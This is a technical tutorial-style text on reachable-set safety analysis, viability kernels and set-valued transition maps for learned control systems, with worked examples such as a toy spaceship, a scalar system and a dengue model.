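# Set-valued transition maps and reachable-set safety analysis for learned control systems

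## States, actions and unavoidable failure

Reachable-set safety analysis is a family of methods for proving that a controlled machine, such as a robot, a car or an aircraft, stays out of conditions it must never enter. The methods work on whole sets of states at once, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time, so it can find a failure but cannot rule one out. Industry relies on simulation because it scales, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes. When part of the system is learned from data, or outside disturbances act on it, we can often predict only a set of possible next states. A set-valued transition map is a function that returns this set. The basic ideas also apply when each action has exactly one outcome, and they are easier to see in that case.

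### The parts of a control system

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that fixes everything about the present that bears on what happens next. For a small car on a race track, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use five numbers: two for position, then heading, speed and rate of turn. An *action* is whatever the machine can set at a given moment, here its forward acceleration and its angular acceleration. A *controller* (a "policy" in reinforcement learning) is a function $\pi$ that picks an action for each state, $a = \pi(s)$. The *transition map* $T$ gives the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$:

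$$s' = T(s,a).$$

A *state-action pair* is a state together with one action taken in it, or a point in the combined space of states and actions. The *failure set* $S_F$ contains the states the system must never enter. The designer chooses these states, and they need not involve physical damage. The car fails if it leaves the track or if its speed leaves the range from 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second.

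Physical systems move continuously, so modellers build a transition map that works in steps by following the motion over an interval whose length they choose. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied a simple model of a running robot in which one step is a whole stride, from the top of one leap to the top of the next. The state is a single number, the share of the robot's energy that is in height rather than forward speed. The action is the angle at which the leg meets the ground. They simulated the stride for every combination on a grid of 800 states by 800 actions and stored the results in a table, which is a simple form of transition map. A stride fails if the body hits the ground or reverses direction at any point. Checking only the tops of the leaps could miss a fall between them.

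A control system is *learned* when at least one of its parts comes from data. A safety analyst has to know which part, because the possible errors depend on it. The learned part may be the model. Fisac and colleagues, for example, fitted a statistical model of a quadcopter's dynamics and disturbances and computed a cautious safe region from it. It may be the controller, as in the systems of Akinwande and colleagues, where the designer supplies the equations of motion and a neural network picks the actions. Researchers can also use trials, without fitting a model, to learn the safety constraint, which is the rule about which actions the controller may take in which states. Some systems learn several of these together. A wrong model gives wrong predictions of the next state, and a wrong constraint permits a fatal action. A neural controller used with exact equations introduces neither error,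 but it is very hard to reason about.

### Intact and already doomed

Forbidding every action whose next state lies in the failure set does not guarantee safety, because the system may already be in a state from which failure is unavoidable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that can be at one of five heights, numbered from the top down, where height 5 is a crash. Gravity is stronger near the ground. At each step the ship can let itself fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. From heights 1, 2 and 3 it can stay up forever. At height 4 it has not yet crashed, but no sequence of actions can prevent it from crashing.

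If some action at height 4 led back up to height 3, the ship could carry on safely, and if some action held it at height 4, it could repeat that action forever. Neither action exists, so every action leads to a crash at the next step. A controller can therefore follow the obvious rule all the way to height 4 and then have no permitted action left. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes more generally how a constraint that only keeps the system out of the failure set at each step may eventually become impossible to satisfy.

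Height 3 is safe, but only one action there avoids eventual failure. The ship can no longer get back to heights 1 or 2, so that action must keep it at height 3. This shows that a state can be safe even if the ship cannot reach any other safe state from it.

How large is the doomed region in practice? Heim and colleagues also give the ship continuous dynamics, and there the answer takes one line of algebra. Let $s$ be the distance below the top, with the ground at $s = 2$, and let the thrust $a$ lie between 0 and 0.5. The ship sinks at the rate

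$$\dot{s} = 0.1 + \tanh(0.75\,s) - a.$$

Full thrust balances gravity where $0.1 + \tanh(0.75\,s) = 0.5$, at about $s = 0.56$. Above this height, some level of thrust can hold the ship still, but below it gravity exceeds full thrust and keeps growing as the ship sinks. The ship is therefore still flying but cannot avoid hitting the ground over roughly 72% of the distance from $s = 0$ to the ground.

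That share is unusually large because Heim and colleagues tuned the example to make it so. In the running models of Heim and Spröwitz it is nearly zero, since almost every stride that ends upright leaves the robot in a state from which it can keep running forever. The race car lies between the two. Wang and colleagues computed the largest set of states from which the car can stay within its limits. At low speed that set reaches close to the edge of the track, but it shrinks away from the edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A car heading straight for a wall at 1.5 metres per second needs roughly 0.9 metres to avoid it, even if it brakes and turns as hard as the model allows. Half a metre from the wall, the car is still on the track but can no longer avoid failure.

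Authors use the word "safe" in two ways. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls every state outside the failure set safe, and notes that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. Wang and colleagues reserve "safe set" for states from which the system can remain in that set. The meaning of a claim that a system "stays in safe states" therefore depends on which definition is used. Under the first, a spaceship that can no longer avoid failure is still in a safe state until it fails.

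### The viability kernel and the viable pairs

The *viability kernel* $S_V$ is the largest set of states outside the failure set such that every state in it has at least one action leading back into it:

$$\text{for every } s \in S_V \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } T(s,a) \in S_V.$$

The definition replaces an endless prediction with a condition on single steps, because each good action leads to a state that has another good action, and so on without limit. There is always a largest set with this property, because the union of such sets also has it, with each state keeping the action it already had. For the toy spaceship, height 3 alone has the property, but the kernel is the larger set of heights 1, 2 and 3, which also has it.

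Every state outside the kernel has either failed or is doomed to fail, whatever the controller does. When the number of states is finite, Heim and colleagues also bound the time to failure. A run through doomed states never visits the same state twice, since a controller that could return to a state could repeat the loop forever and never fail. With $n$ doomed states, failure therefore comes within $n$ steps.

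In continuous systems, however, no fixed amount of looking ahead will catch every state from which failure is unavoidable. A ship that starts just below its balance point sinks very slowly under full thrust, and the closer it starts to that point, the longer it takes to hit the ground. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) gives this as the reason for working with sets, because a controller that relied on prediction alone would have to predict over a horizon of unknown length.

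Avoiding failure for ever is also a strong requirement for a system with noise. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) keeps the infinite horizon but defines the kernel by avoiding failure with probability one. The Dyna-style work allows unbounded noise, which rules out infinite-horizon claims, so its kernel requires avoiding failure only with high probability over a finite number of steps. Both guarantees are weaker than the deterministic one, and a result about one kind of kernel needs a separate argument before it applies to another.

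The kernel tells an engineer where the machine may be. A controller needs to know what it may do, and for that the useful object is the set of *viable pairs*, the state-action pairs that lead into the kernel:

$$Q_V = \{(s,a) : s \notin S_F,\; T(s,a) \in S_V\}.$$

*Projection onto the state space* drops the action from each state-action pair and keeps the state. Projecting the set of viable pairs gives exactly the kernel. Every state in the kernel has an action that leads back into the kernel, so it appears in some viable pair. Conversely, any state that appears in a viable pair could be added to the kernel without breaking the kernel's defining property. Since the kernel is already the largest set with that property, it must contain the state. An iterative algorithm for finding both sets uses this relationship.

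Massiani, Heim and Trimpe conclude that a controller is safe from every state in the kernel if and only if every pair it chooses is viable. Any other pair leads out of the kernel, and from there to failure, so the condition is necessary. It is sufficient because every viable pair leads to a state that has a viable pair of its own.

A controller can use only some of the viable pairs, but not every selection works. Suppose a designer removes the spaceship's only viable pair at height 3. If a remaining pair still leads down to height 3, the ship can arrive there with no allowed action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe call a set of pairs a *control constraint* if all its next states lie in its own projection onto the state space, so that every state reached has an allowed action. The viable pairs form the largest control constraint.

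Analysing states without actions also loses information. Heim and Spröwitz compared a robot leg that acts as a linear spring with a jointed leg whose stiffness varies as it bends. The two designs have the same viability kernel, so an analyst who looked only at states would call them equally safe. But the jointed leg has a 36% larger set of viable state-action pairs. More landing angles work from the same starting states, which leaves more room for a controller that is imprecise or still learning.

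### Looking forward and looking backward

The *forward reachable set* is the set of all states a system can be in after a given number of steps from a given starting set. Under a fixed controller $\pi$ and a starting set $R_0$, one computes it step by step:

$$R_{k+1} = \{T(s,\pi(s)) : s \in R_k\}.$$

If none of the sets $R_0, R_1, \dots, R_N$ touches the failure set, every run from the starting set is safe for $N$ steps. Checking only $R_N$ is not enough, because a run can enter the failure set and leave it before step $N$. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a reachable *set*, which concerns the end of the period, from a reachable *tube*, which covers every moment within it and is therefore the one needed for a safety check.

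A forward calculation of this kind checks one controller. If the tube touches the failure set, that controller can fail (assuming the computed sets are exact), but a better controller might succeed from the same starting states. Collecting every state that any sequence of actions can produce would show whether failure is possible, but not whether it is unavoidable. For the continuous spaceship, this calculation would mark every height as unsafe, because with its thrusters off the ship sinks from any height and eventually hits the ground.

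To find the states from which failure can be avoided, the analyst starts with the failure set and works backward to the earlier states that lead into it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The failure set contains the states in which they are already too close. The backward reachable set contains the states from which they could end up too close despite the best efforts of the aircraft under control, with the other aircraft treated as an opponent. Bansal and colleagues call this the "effective" unsafe set, as opposed to the actual one. The spaceship at height 4 is in the effective unsafe set but not in the actual one.

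Assumptions about the actions also matter for backward reachable sets. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) distinguishes a maximal set, which contains the states from which the system can be controlled to reach a target, from a minimal set, which contains the states that lead to the target under all possible controls. The maximal set is appropriate when the target is a goal, and the minimal set when it is an obstacle. If the target is the set of failure states, the tube version of the minimal set, extended over all future time, contains every state that has failed or cannot avoid failing. The remaining states form the viability kernel. Treating a goal as an obstacle, or an obstacle as a goal, gives wrong answers. Heim and colleagues mention a walking robot whose path to its destination is blocked. It cannot reach the target, but it can stand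 forever without falling.

*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2006) examines eight such constructions. All eight work for safety analysis when the input is a worst-case disturbance, but only the backward tube always gives the correct answer when the input is a control that the designer will use as well as possible. Forward analysis is therefore sound for a finished controller but unreliable for determining what the best controller could achieve.

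Forward analysis dominates work on neural-network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of propagating sets backward through a network. Mitchell also warns that backward constructions are more prone to numerical problems. Engineers often choose between forward and backward analysis based on what they can compute, so readers should check that the chosen analysis still answers the relevant safety question.

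### Where the ideas come from

The viability kernel comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s onward to study how systems evolve under constraints they must never violate, in economics and biology as much as in engineering. Control theorists reached much the same object by studying set invariance. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) is a standard overview of that work. Control theorists call a set *control invariant* if every state in it has some control that keeps the system inside, and *forward* or *positively invariant* if the system stays inside under one particular controller. The viability kernel is then the largest control-invariant set outside the failure set. Reachability analysis describes the same problems using forward and backward reachable sets and tubes, and much of the software comes from that field.

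Two methods from this literature recur in work on learned systems. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state the smallest signed distance to the failure set that the system will reach under the best possible control. The states where this value is non-negative make up the largest safe set. A control barrier function is non-negative only at states outside the failure set, and some available action can always keep it from falling too fast as it nears zero. A controller that always chooses such an action never leaves the region where the function is non-negative.

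## Writing the next state as a set

The viability kernel is only as reliable as the transition map used to compute it. If the predicted next state is just inside the kernel but the machine's actual next state is just outside, an action that looked viable has made failure unavoidable. An error of the same size in the middle of the kernel would have done no harm.

A *set-valued transition map* $F$ makes room for such errors. $F(s,a)$ is the set of all next states that the analyst considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. The usual way to build it is to give the transition map a third input, $w$, which stands for everything that affects the next state but that the controller does not choose. If $w$ can take any value in a set $W$, then

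$$F(s,a) = \{f(s,a,w) : w \in W\}.$$

If $W$ contains only one value, each $F(s,a)$ contains only one state, and we are back to the ordinary transition map $T$.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The most familiar source is an outside disturbance. Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, give the examples of road curvature for a car and wind for a turbine. $W$ can also include the actions of other agents. For the two aircraft mentioned earlier, $W$ would contain every manoeuvre available to the aircraft we do not control.

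Model error enters in the same way. *Scalable Techniques for the Computation of Viable and Reachable Sets* (Kaynama, 2012) uses the disturbance to represent any unknown but bounded uncertainty in the model, as well as outside forces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it to cover bounded differences between a simulator and the physical system. This is convenient for learned models because an analyst who can bound the error does not need to know its form.

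$F(s,a)$ can also contain many states when the physical system is deterministic but the description of the state leaves something out. Kaynama splits large systems into smaller ones that take less computation to analyse, and treats the effect of one part on another as an artificial disturbance. Storing states on a grid has a similar effect, since the predicted next state rarely falls exactly on a grid point. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara, 2017), a study of dengue fever, counts a next state as safe only if all the grid points around it are safe, so in effect it treats those points as a set of possible outcomes.

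Unmeasured quantities are harder to handle. The dengue model tracks the infected shares of people and mosquitoes, but the health authority had no data on mosquitoes. To fit the model, Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara assumed that the infected share of mosquitoes was three times that of people at the start of the outbreak. They report that other choices gave similar results. An analyst who did not want to rely on such a guess would have to collect the next states for every possible infected share of mosquitoes.

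The effects of these sources add up, so if wind can move the next state by 0.1 and model error by another 0.1, $W$ has to allow for a total of 0.2.

A probability distribution over next states contains more information than the set $F(s,a)$. LaValle (2020), in *10.1.2 Forward Projections and Backprojections*, distinguishes nondeterministic uncertainty, where the planner computes a set of possible future states, from probabilistic uncertainty, where it computes a distribution over them. To turn a distribution into a set, the analyst keeps every possible outcome and discards the probabilities, so a daily gust and a once-a-century gust are treated the same.

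In return, the analyst no longer has to know probabilities or assume that successive disturbances are independent. A safety proof for $F$ holds even if an opponent picks the worst $w$ at every step, as long as $w$ stays in $W$.

### The cautious test and the optimistic test

Under a point-valued map, the next state is either in the safe set or outside it. A set of possible next states can also lie partly inside, and the analyst then has to decide whether the action counts as safe. Let $K$ be the safe set. A pair $(s,a)$ passes the *cautious test* if all its possible next states are safe, and the *optimistic test* if at least one of them is:

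$$\text{cautious: } F(s,a) \subseteq K, \qquad \text{optimistic: } F(s,a) \cap K \neq \emptyset.$$

*Backprojections* (LaValle, 2020) gives a small example of how much the set of positions from which a robot might reach a target can differ from the set from which it is certain to. The robot stands on an integer and moves two places left or right, but chance can shift its landing point by one place either way. The target is the set of positions −1, 0 and 1. The robot might land there from any of the nine positions from −4 to 4, but it can be certain of doing so only from −2 and 2, neither of which is in the target. Unless the robot is allowed to stop, it has to move even when it is already on 0, and it could end up on 3.

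The cautious test must also be applied to the safe set as a whole. From −2, a move to the right is guaranteed to land on one of −1, 0 and 1, but not on any particular one of them. An analyst who checks the target states one at a time and pools the answers will therefore miss −2. Checking one at a time works with the optimistic test or with a point-valued map.

If nobody controls $w$, a safety claim needs the cautious test. The *robust kernel* $K_F$ is the largest set of states outside the failure set such that

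$$\text{for every } s \in K_F \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } F(s,a) \subseteq K_F.$$

This definition replaces the single next state in the definition of the viability kernel with the whole set of possible next states, and a largest such set exists for the same reason as before. The *viable pairs* are now the state-action pairs whose possible next states all lie in $K_F$. As in the point-valued case, a controller that starts in the kernel is safe if and only if it chooses a viable pair in every state it can reach. Liu and Ozay state this result for systems with disturbances, where "safe" means never failing, whatever values $w$ takes in $W$.

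The empty set is a subset of every set, so a pair $(s,a)$ for which $F(s,a)$ is empty automatically passes the cautious test. If a learned model gives no prediction for unfamiliar pairs, the software has to mark those pairs as unsafe explicitly.

### The same notation for opposite questions

Set-valued maps are much older than learned control. Their continuous-time counterpart is the *differential inclusion*, written $\dot{x} \in F(x)$, which allows a set of velocities at each state instead of the single velocity given by a differential equation. Dry friction is a standard example. A block at rest can experience any friction force up to a limit, so its position and velocity alone do not determine the force. *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* traces differential inclusions to Marchaud and Zaremba in the early 1930s and credits the schools around Ważewski and Filippov with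 the mathematical foundations.

The notation $s' \in F(s)$ can mean different things in viability theory and robust control. Viability theorists often use $F(s) = \{T(s,a) : a \in A\}$, the set of next states the controller can choose between, and call a state viable if at least one path from it stays safe. In robust control, the set contains possible next states that the controller does not choose between, so every path has to stay safe. A larger $F(s)$ therefore gives the controller more options in viability theory but makes safety harder to guarantee in robust control.

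Viability theory does have separate terms for what the controller does not choose. Kaynama uses *invariance kernel* for the states from which the system stays within its constraints under all possible inputs. *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* calls a system "tychastic", after Tyche, the Greek goddess of fortune, when its motion depends on a disturbance that no decision maker controls. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) combines controls with such disturbances, and proposes the resulting kernel as a basis for agreement among people who share a natural resource. Robust kernels therefore appear under several names:

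| Name | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal robust controlled invariant set | Control theory | Liu and Ozay |
| Discriminating kernel | Viability theory, differential games | Kaynama |
| Guaranteed viability kernel | Controlled tychastic systems | *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* |
| Robust viability kernel | Epidemic control, reinforcement learning | Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara; Chenevert and colleagues |

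The term "robust viability kernel" does not specify a time horizon. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara use it for safety over 60 days, while Chenevert and colleagues use it for safety over an infinite horizon. Papers on reachability may instead compute the kernel's complement, which Kaynama calls the robust minimal reachable tube of the failure set.

### A larger set gives a smaller kernel

Enlarging $F$ can only shrink the robust kernel or leave it unchanged. To prove this, let $F$ and $G$ be two set-valued maps with $F(s,a) \subseteq G(s,a)$ for every pair, and let $K_F$ and $K_G$ be their robust kernels for the same failure set. Take any state $s$ in $K_G$. By definition it has an action $a$ with $G(s,a) \subseteq K_G$, and for that action

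$$F(s,a) \subseteq G(s,a) \subseteq K_G.$$

So every state in $K_G$ has an action that keeps all the next states under $F$ inside $K_G$. $K_G$ also contains no failure states, so it has the property that defines the robust kernel of $F$. Since $K_F$ is the largest set with that property, $K_G \subseteq K_F$.

Set-valued models are useful when the true transition map is unknown. If the true next state always lies in $F(s,a)$, a condition called *containment*, then the true map is smaller than $F$, so the robust kernel lies inside the true viability kernel. The analyst may exclude some safe states but will never include one from which failure is unavoidable. This guarantee still holds if the analyst replaces an awkwardly shaped $F(s,a)$ with a simple box that contains it.

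Under the optimistic test, by contrast, a larger $F(s,a)$ is more likely to overlap the safe set, so a system appears safer when the analyst knows less about it.

The proof doesn't show how fast the kernel shrinks. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara examined this for the 2013 dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia. In their model, the action is the amount of fumigation, and the system fails if more than 0.001% of the population is infected on any day. The infection rates for mosquitoes and people are uncertain. They compared three nested choices of $W$: the fitted rates alone (about 0.077 and 0.072 per day), ranges of 0 to 5 and 0 to 25, and ranges twice as wide. The middle ranges removed a large part of the kernel for the fitted rates, and the widest removed more. Starting from a state that was viable only under the fitted rates would therefore give false confidence.

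### A worked example

A system with a single number as its state shows the size of these effects exactly. Let

$$x' = 1.2x + u + w, \qquad |x| \le 10, \quad |u| \le 1, \quad |w| \le b.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $w$ the disturbance, and failure means $|x| > 10$. Without action or disturbance, $x$ grows by 20% at each step. The problem is symmetric about zero, so each kernel is an interval $[-c, c]$, and we can describe it by its half-width $c$. We start with $b = 0.2$.

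Suppose the analyst ignores $w$. At the upper edge $x = c$, the best action is $u = -1$, and it has to bring the state back to $c$ or below:

$$1.2c - 1 \le c, \quad\text{so}\quad c \le 5.$$

The interval $[-5, 5]$ works because states nearer zero are easier to keep inside it. No state above 5 can be included, because even with $u = -1$ the next state exceeds 5 by at least $1.2(x - 5)$. The excess grows by 20% a step until the system fails, which takes 13 steps from $x = 5.5$.

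Under the cautious test, the chosen action must work even if $w = +0.2$. At the edge this means

$$1.2c - 1 + 0.2 \le c, \quad\text{so}\quad c \le 4.$$

From $x = 4$ with $u = -1$, the possible next states run from 3.6 to 4, all inside the interval. Above 4, a disturbance that stays at +0.2 makes the excess over 4 grow by 20% per step. From 4.5, the system therefore fails at step 14 in the worst case, even though the controller applies its maximum corrective input at every step. An analysis that ignores $w$ would make 4.5 look safe.

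Under the optimistic test, a disturbance of −0.2 may help the controller:

$$1.2c - 1 - 0.2 \le c, \quad\text{so}\quad c \le 6.$$

The kernel at $b = 0.2$ therefore has half-width 4, 5 or 6, depending on how the analyst treats $w$. If the analyst instead merges $u$ and $w$ into one inclusion, $x'$ can be anywhere between $1.2x - 1.2$ and $1.2x + 1.2$. The kernel then has half-width 6 if only some path must be safe, and is empty if every path must be safe. Neither requirement gives the cautious answer of 4, because the merged set no longer shows which part of the motion the controller can choose.

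For other values of $b$, the cautious condition is $1.2c - 1 + b \le c$, which gives

$$c = 5(1 - b).$$

It is tempting to conclude that the kernel shrinks steadily and vanishes at $b = 1$. It actually vanishes earlier. Whatever the controller does, the possible next states cover an interval of half-width $b$, and that interval has to fit inside the kernel. This requires

$$b \le 5(1 - b), \quad\text{so}\quad b \le \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

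The kernel still has half-width 5/6 at $b = 5/6$, but it is empty for any larger $b$. No smaller or oddly shaped kernel exists either, because every state beyond $5(1-b)$ can be driven to failure, and the remaining states span too short an interval to hold all the outcomes of even one action. A designer who extrapolates linearly from how the kernel shrinks at small disturbances would not predict this sudden loss.

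### Acting before or after the disturbance

The cautious test assumes that the controller commits to an action before it knows $w$. The action then has to work for every $w$:

$$\text{there is an } a \text{ such that, for every } w, \; f(s,a,w) \in K.$$

A car with a camera may know the curvature of the next stretch of road before it steers. It can choose a different action for each $w$, which is easier:

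$$\text{for every } w \text{ there is an } a \text{ such that } f(s,a,w) \in K.$$

In the scalar example, a controller that sees $w$ before acting only has to bring each outcome back into the kernel separately, rather than fit a whole interval of outcomes inside it. The hardest case is still $x = c$ with $w = b$, so the half-width is still $5(1-b)$, but the formula now holds up to $b = 1$. At $b = 0.9$, this controller has a kernel of half-width 0.5, while the controller that acts first has no safe states. From $x = 0.5$ with $w = 0.9$, for example, the action $u = -1$ keeps the state at 0.5. At $b = 1$, the kernel contains only $x = 0$, where the controller cancels each disturbance with $u = -w$.

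For $b = 0.2$, however, the half-width is 4 whether or not the controller observes the disturbance first, because at the edge it must push back with full force whatever the disturbance is.

$F(s,a)$ alone cannot describe a controller that sees $w$ before choosing an action, because it gives the possible outcomes of each action without recording which outcomes of different actions belong to the same $w$. Liu and Ozay solve this by enlarging the state to $(s,w)$, where $w$ is the known disturbance. The only unknown is then the next disturbance, and the cautious test applies as before.

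*On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021) gives a formula for the half-width of the enlarged kernel in systems of this scalar type. The half-width grows with the number of disturbances known in advance. For our numbers, it is about 4.33 with one known disturbance, 5.2 with five and 5.7 with ten, approaching the optimistic value of 6. But these figures are based on counting a state as safe if the controller can cope with *some* forecast. The state 4.33, for example, is safe only if the forecast is a helpful −0.2. If we require safety under every possible forecast, the same formula gives 4 however far ahead the controller can see, because one possible forecast is +0.2 at every step.

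The optimistic kernel does limit what better sensors can achieve. Liu and Ozay compute it from a "disturbance collaborative system", in which the controller chooses $w$ as well as $u$. From a state outside that kernel, no controller can keep the system safe, however much it knows in advance. The later paper shows that, for linear systems that meet certain conditions, the gap to this limit shrinks exponentially as the forecast gets longer. But the earlier one gives an example where the limit is never approached. If $x' = u + d$, with $|x|$ and $|u|$ at most 1 and $|d|$ up to 5, every allowed state is in the optimistic kernel, since $d$ could be small. Yet no controller can keep the system safe, even with a perfect forecast, because its input is too weak to cancel a disturbance of 5.

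A formula usually shows the order of moves. Chenevert and colleagues take a maximum over actions outside a minimum over disturbances, so the action comes first and the disturbance can respond to it. In continuous time, both sides act at every moment, so the rules are subtler. Kaynama lets the disturbance respond to the control up to the present moment but not to its future values, which gives the disturbance a slight advantage. He then assumes *Isaacs' condition*, under which swapping the order makes no difference. The condition holds, for instance, when control and disturbance enter the equations of motion as separate added terms.

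They are also separate added terms in the scalar example, but there the order matters greatly when $b$ is between 5/6 and 1. The difference comes from the length of the step. The limit 5/6 is 1 divided by the growth factor, 1.2. If the controller acted often enough that the state grew by only 2% between actions, it could handle disturbances up to 98% of its own strength without seeing them first. A continuous-time result about the order of moves may therefore fail for a controller that acts only occasionally.

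### Are worst-case sets too cautious?

Critics of set-valued models object that a robust kernel is too conservative because it guards against events that will probably never happen. The dengue study partly supports this objection. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara note that their disturbances may jump from one extreme to the other every day, and that this contributes to the small kernels. Real infection rates are unlikely to behave like that, but a set-valued map does not link one step's $w$ to the next, so it cannot represent an unknown rate that stays constant.

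Much of the caution, however, comes from the choice of $W$. The upper limit of 25 for the infection rate in people, roughly 350 times the fitted rate, is the product of five bites a day, certain infection from each bite and five mosquitoes per person. Each factor is at the top of its own range, and $W$ allows all three extremes on the same day. A tighter set based on how these factors vary together would give a larger kernel under the same cautious test.

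The objection is stronger when the noise has no bound. If $w$ follows a normal distribution, it can take any value, however unlikely. In the scalar example, $F(x,u)$ is then the entire number line, and the robust kernel is empty for every limit on $x$. The analysis is of no use to a designer because it rejects every state of every such system.

The usual response is to cut off the noise at a bound and state the risk of exceeding it. Suppose $w$ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a bound of $b = 0.2$, the half-width is 4, and the noise exceeds the bound about once in 22 steps. With $b = 0.3$, the half-width falls to 3.5 and the noise exceeds the bound once in 370 steps. With $b = 0.4$, the half-width is 3 and the noise exceeds the bound once in about 16,000 steps. In this example, raising the bound by one standard deviation reduces the half-width by 0.5. These risks are per step,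 so the chance of exceeding the bound at least once grows with the length of the run.

A disturbance that exceeds the bound does not necessarily cause failure. If the system is at $x = 1$ when one arrives, it will probably still be in the kernel afterwards. The chance of exceeding the bound at least once is therefore an upper limit on the chance of failure, as long as the controller keeps to viable pairs.

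*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) instead works with the risk directly. It defines a stochastic viability kernel at a chosen confidence level as the set of states from which some strategy keeps the system within its constraints with at least that probability. At a level of 1, this kernel equals the robust kernel if there are only countably many possible disturbance sequences and each has a positive probability. At lower levels, it can be larger than the kernel obtained by cutting off the noise, because it also counts the large disturbances that the controller survives. But it requires the whole probability distribution, whereas cutting off the noise requires only the probability of exceeding the cutoff.

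That number can still be hard to justify. The designer of the scalar system could raise the bound to 0.8, or eight standard deviations, and still have a kernel of half-width 1 with almost no stated risk. That risk figure would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the noise is normal, because no realistic amount of data could show how often such rare events occur.

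## Removing unsafe pairs and projecting onto the state space

The definition of the robust kernel is enough to check a proposed answer, but an analyst also needs a way to find one. The standard method starts with too many states and discards those that turn out to be unsafe. Let $S_0$ contain every state outside the failure set. Each round takes the current set $S_k$ and keeps only the state-action pairs whose possible next states all lie inside it:

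$$Q_{k+1} = \{(s,a) : s \in S_k,\; F(s,a) \subseteq S_k\}.$$

It then projects those pairs onto the state space:

$$S_{k+1} = \{s : (s,a) \in Q_{k+1} \text{ for some } a\}.$$

A state is removed from the set when it loses its last pair. Any pairs that led to that state now fail the test too, so the analyst repeats the round until the set of states stops changing. Heim and Spröwitz used this procedure on their running robots with a point-valued map, and using a set-valued map changes only the test.

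Each intermediate set $S_k$ contains the states from which the controller can avoid failure for at least $k$ steps, whatever happens. If round 7 removes a state, unfavorable transitions can make the system fail within seven steps of that state, however well the controller acts. Control theorists have studied such problems since at least 1971, when Bertsekas and Rhodes, in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, looked for feedback guaranteed to keep the state of an uncertain system in a specified region.

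### Why the procedure finds the kernel

If there are $n$ states and finitely many actions, the procedure stops after at most $n + 1$ rounds, because every round that changes the set removes at least one state. When it stops, no failure state is left, and each remaining state has an action whose possible next states all remain too. The robust kernel is the largest set with these two properties, so it contains the final set.

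The procedure also never removes a state that belongs to the kernel $K_F$. All of $K_F$ lies in $S_0$. If all of it lies in $S_k$, then each of its states has an action with

$$F(s,a) \subseteq K_F \subseteq S_k,$$

so that pair passes the test and the state survives the round. The final set is therefore exactly the kernel, and the pairs that remain are the viable pairs.

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses the same induction for systems whose dynamics preserve an order on the states. Roughly, this means that starting higher never leads to a lower outcome. Every $S_k$ is then a *lower set*, meaning that if it contains a state, it contains every lower one. Software therefore needs to store only the set's upper edge.

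### A four-state example

We can work through an example by hand with a spaceship like the earlier one. Its heights run from 1 at the top to 4, and C means a crash. At each step the pilot can hold (leave the thrusters off), push or push strongly. The table gives the next height in calm air and, in brackets, the height a downward gust may cause.

| Height | Hold | Push | Strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
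| 1 | 2 (3) | 1 (2) | 1 (2) |
| 2 | 3 (4) | 2 (3) | 1 (2) |
| 3 | 4 (C) | 4 (C) | 3 (4) |
| 4 | C | C | C |

In calm air, the first round removes the three pairs at height 4, which all lead to C. Height 4 then has no pairs left, so the second round removes hold and push at height 3. Height 3 keeps its strong push, and nothing else changes. The kernel is {1, 2, 3}, with seven viable pairs.

With gusts and the cautious test, the first round also removes hold and push at height 3, because both may end in C. In the second round, strong push at height 3 fails because it may lead to height 4, and hold at height 2 also fails. Height 3 now has no actions left, so the third round removes hold at height 1 and push at height 2.

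| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 9 pairs, {1, 2, 3} | 7 pairs, {1, 2, 3} | |
| Gusts, cautious | 7 pairs, {1, 2, 3} | 5 pairs, {1, 2} | 3 pairs, {1, 2} |
| Gusts, optimistic | 9 pairs, {1, 2, 3} | 7 pairs, {1, 2, 3} | |

The gusts shrink the kernel by a third, from three states to two, but they remove more than half of the viable pairs. The optimistic test gives the same result with gusts as in calm air, so it does not show their effect.

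Height 2 is a safe state, but using push there is unsafe. In calm air, push keeps the ship at height 2. With a gust, the ship can drop to height 3, where a second gust can send it to height 4 despite a strong push, and from height 4 it crashes. A controller that stores only the safe heights, 1 and 2, cannot distinguish push from strong push unless it also has the model and repeats the test for each action. Similarly, in the second round the set of states was already correct, but two of the five remaining pairs were still unsafe.

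### Combining and trimming sets of pairs

The control constraints of Massiani and colleagues carry over to set-valued maps if every possible next state, rather than the single one, has to lie in the set's own projection:

$$F(s,a) \subseteq \text{proj}(Q) \quad \text{for every } (s,a) \in Q.$$

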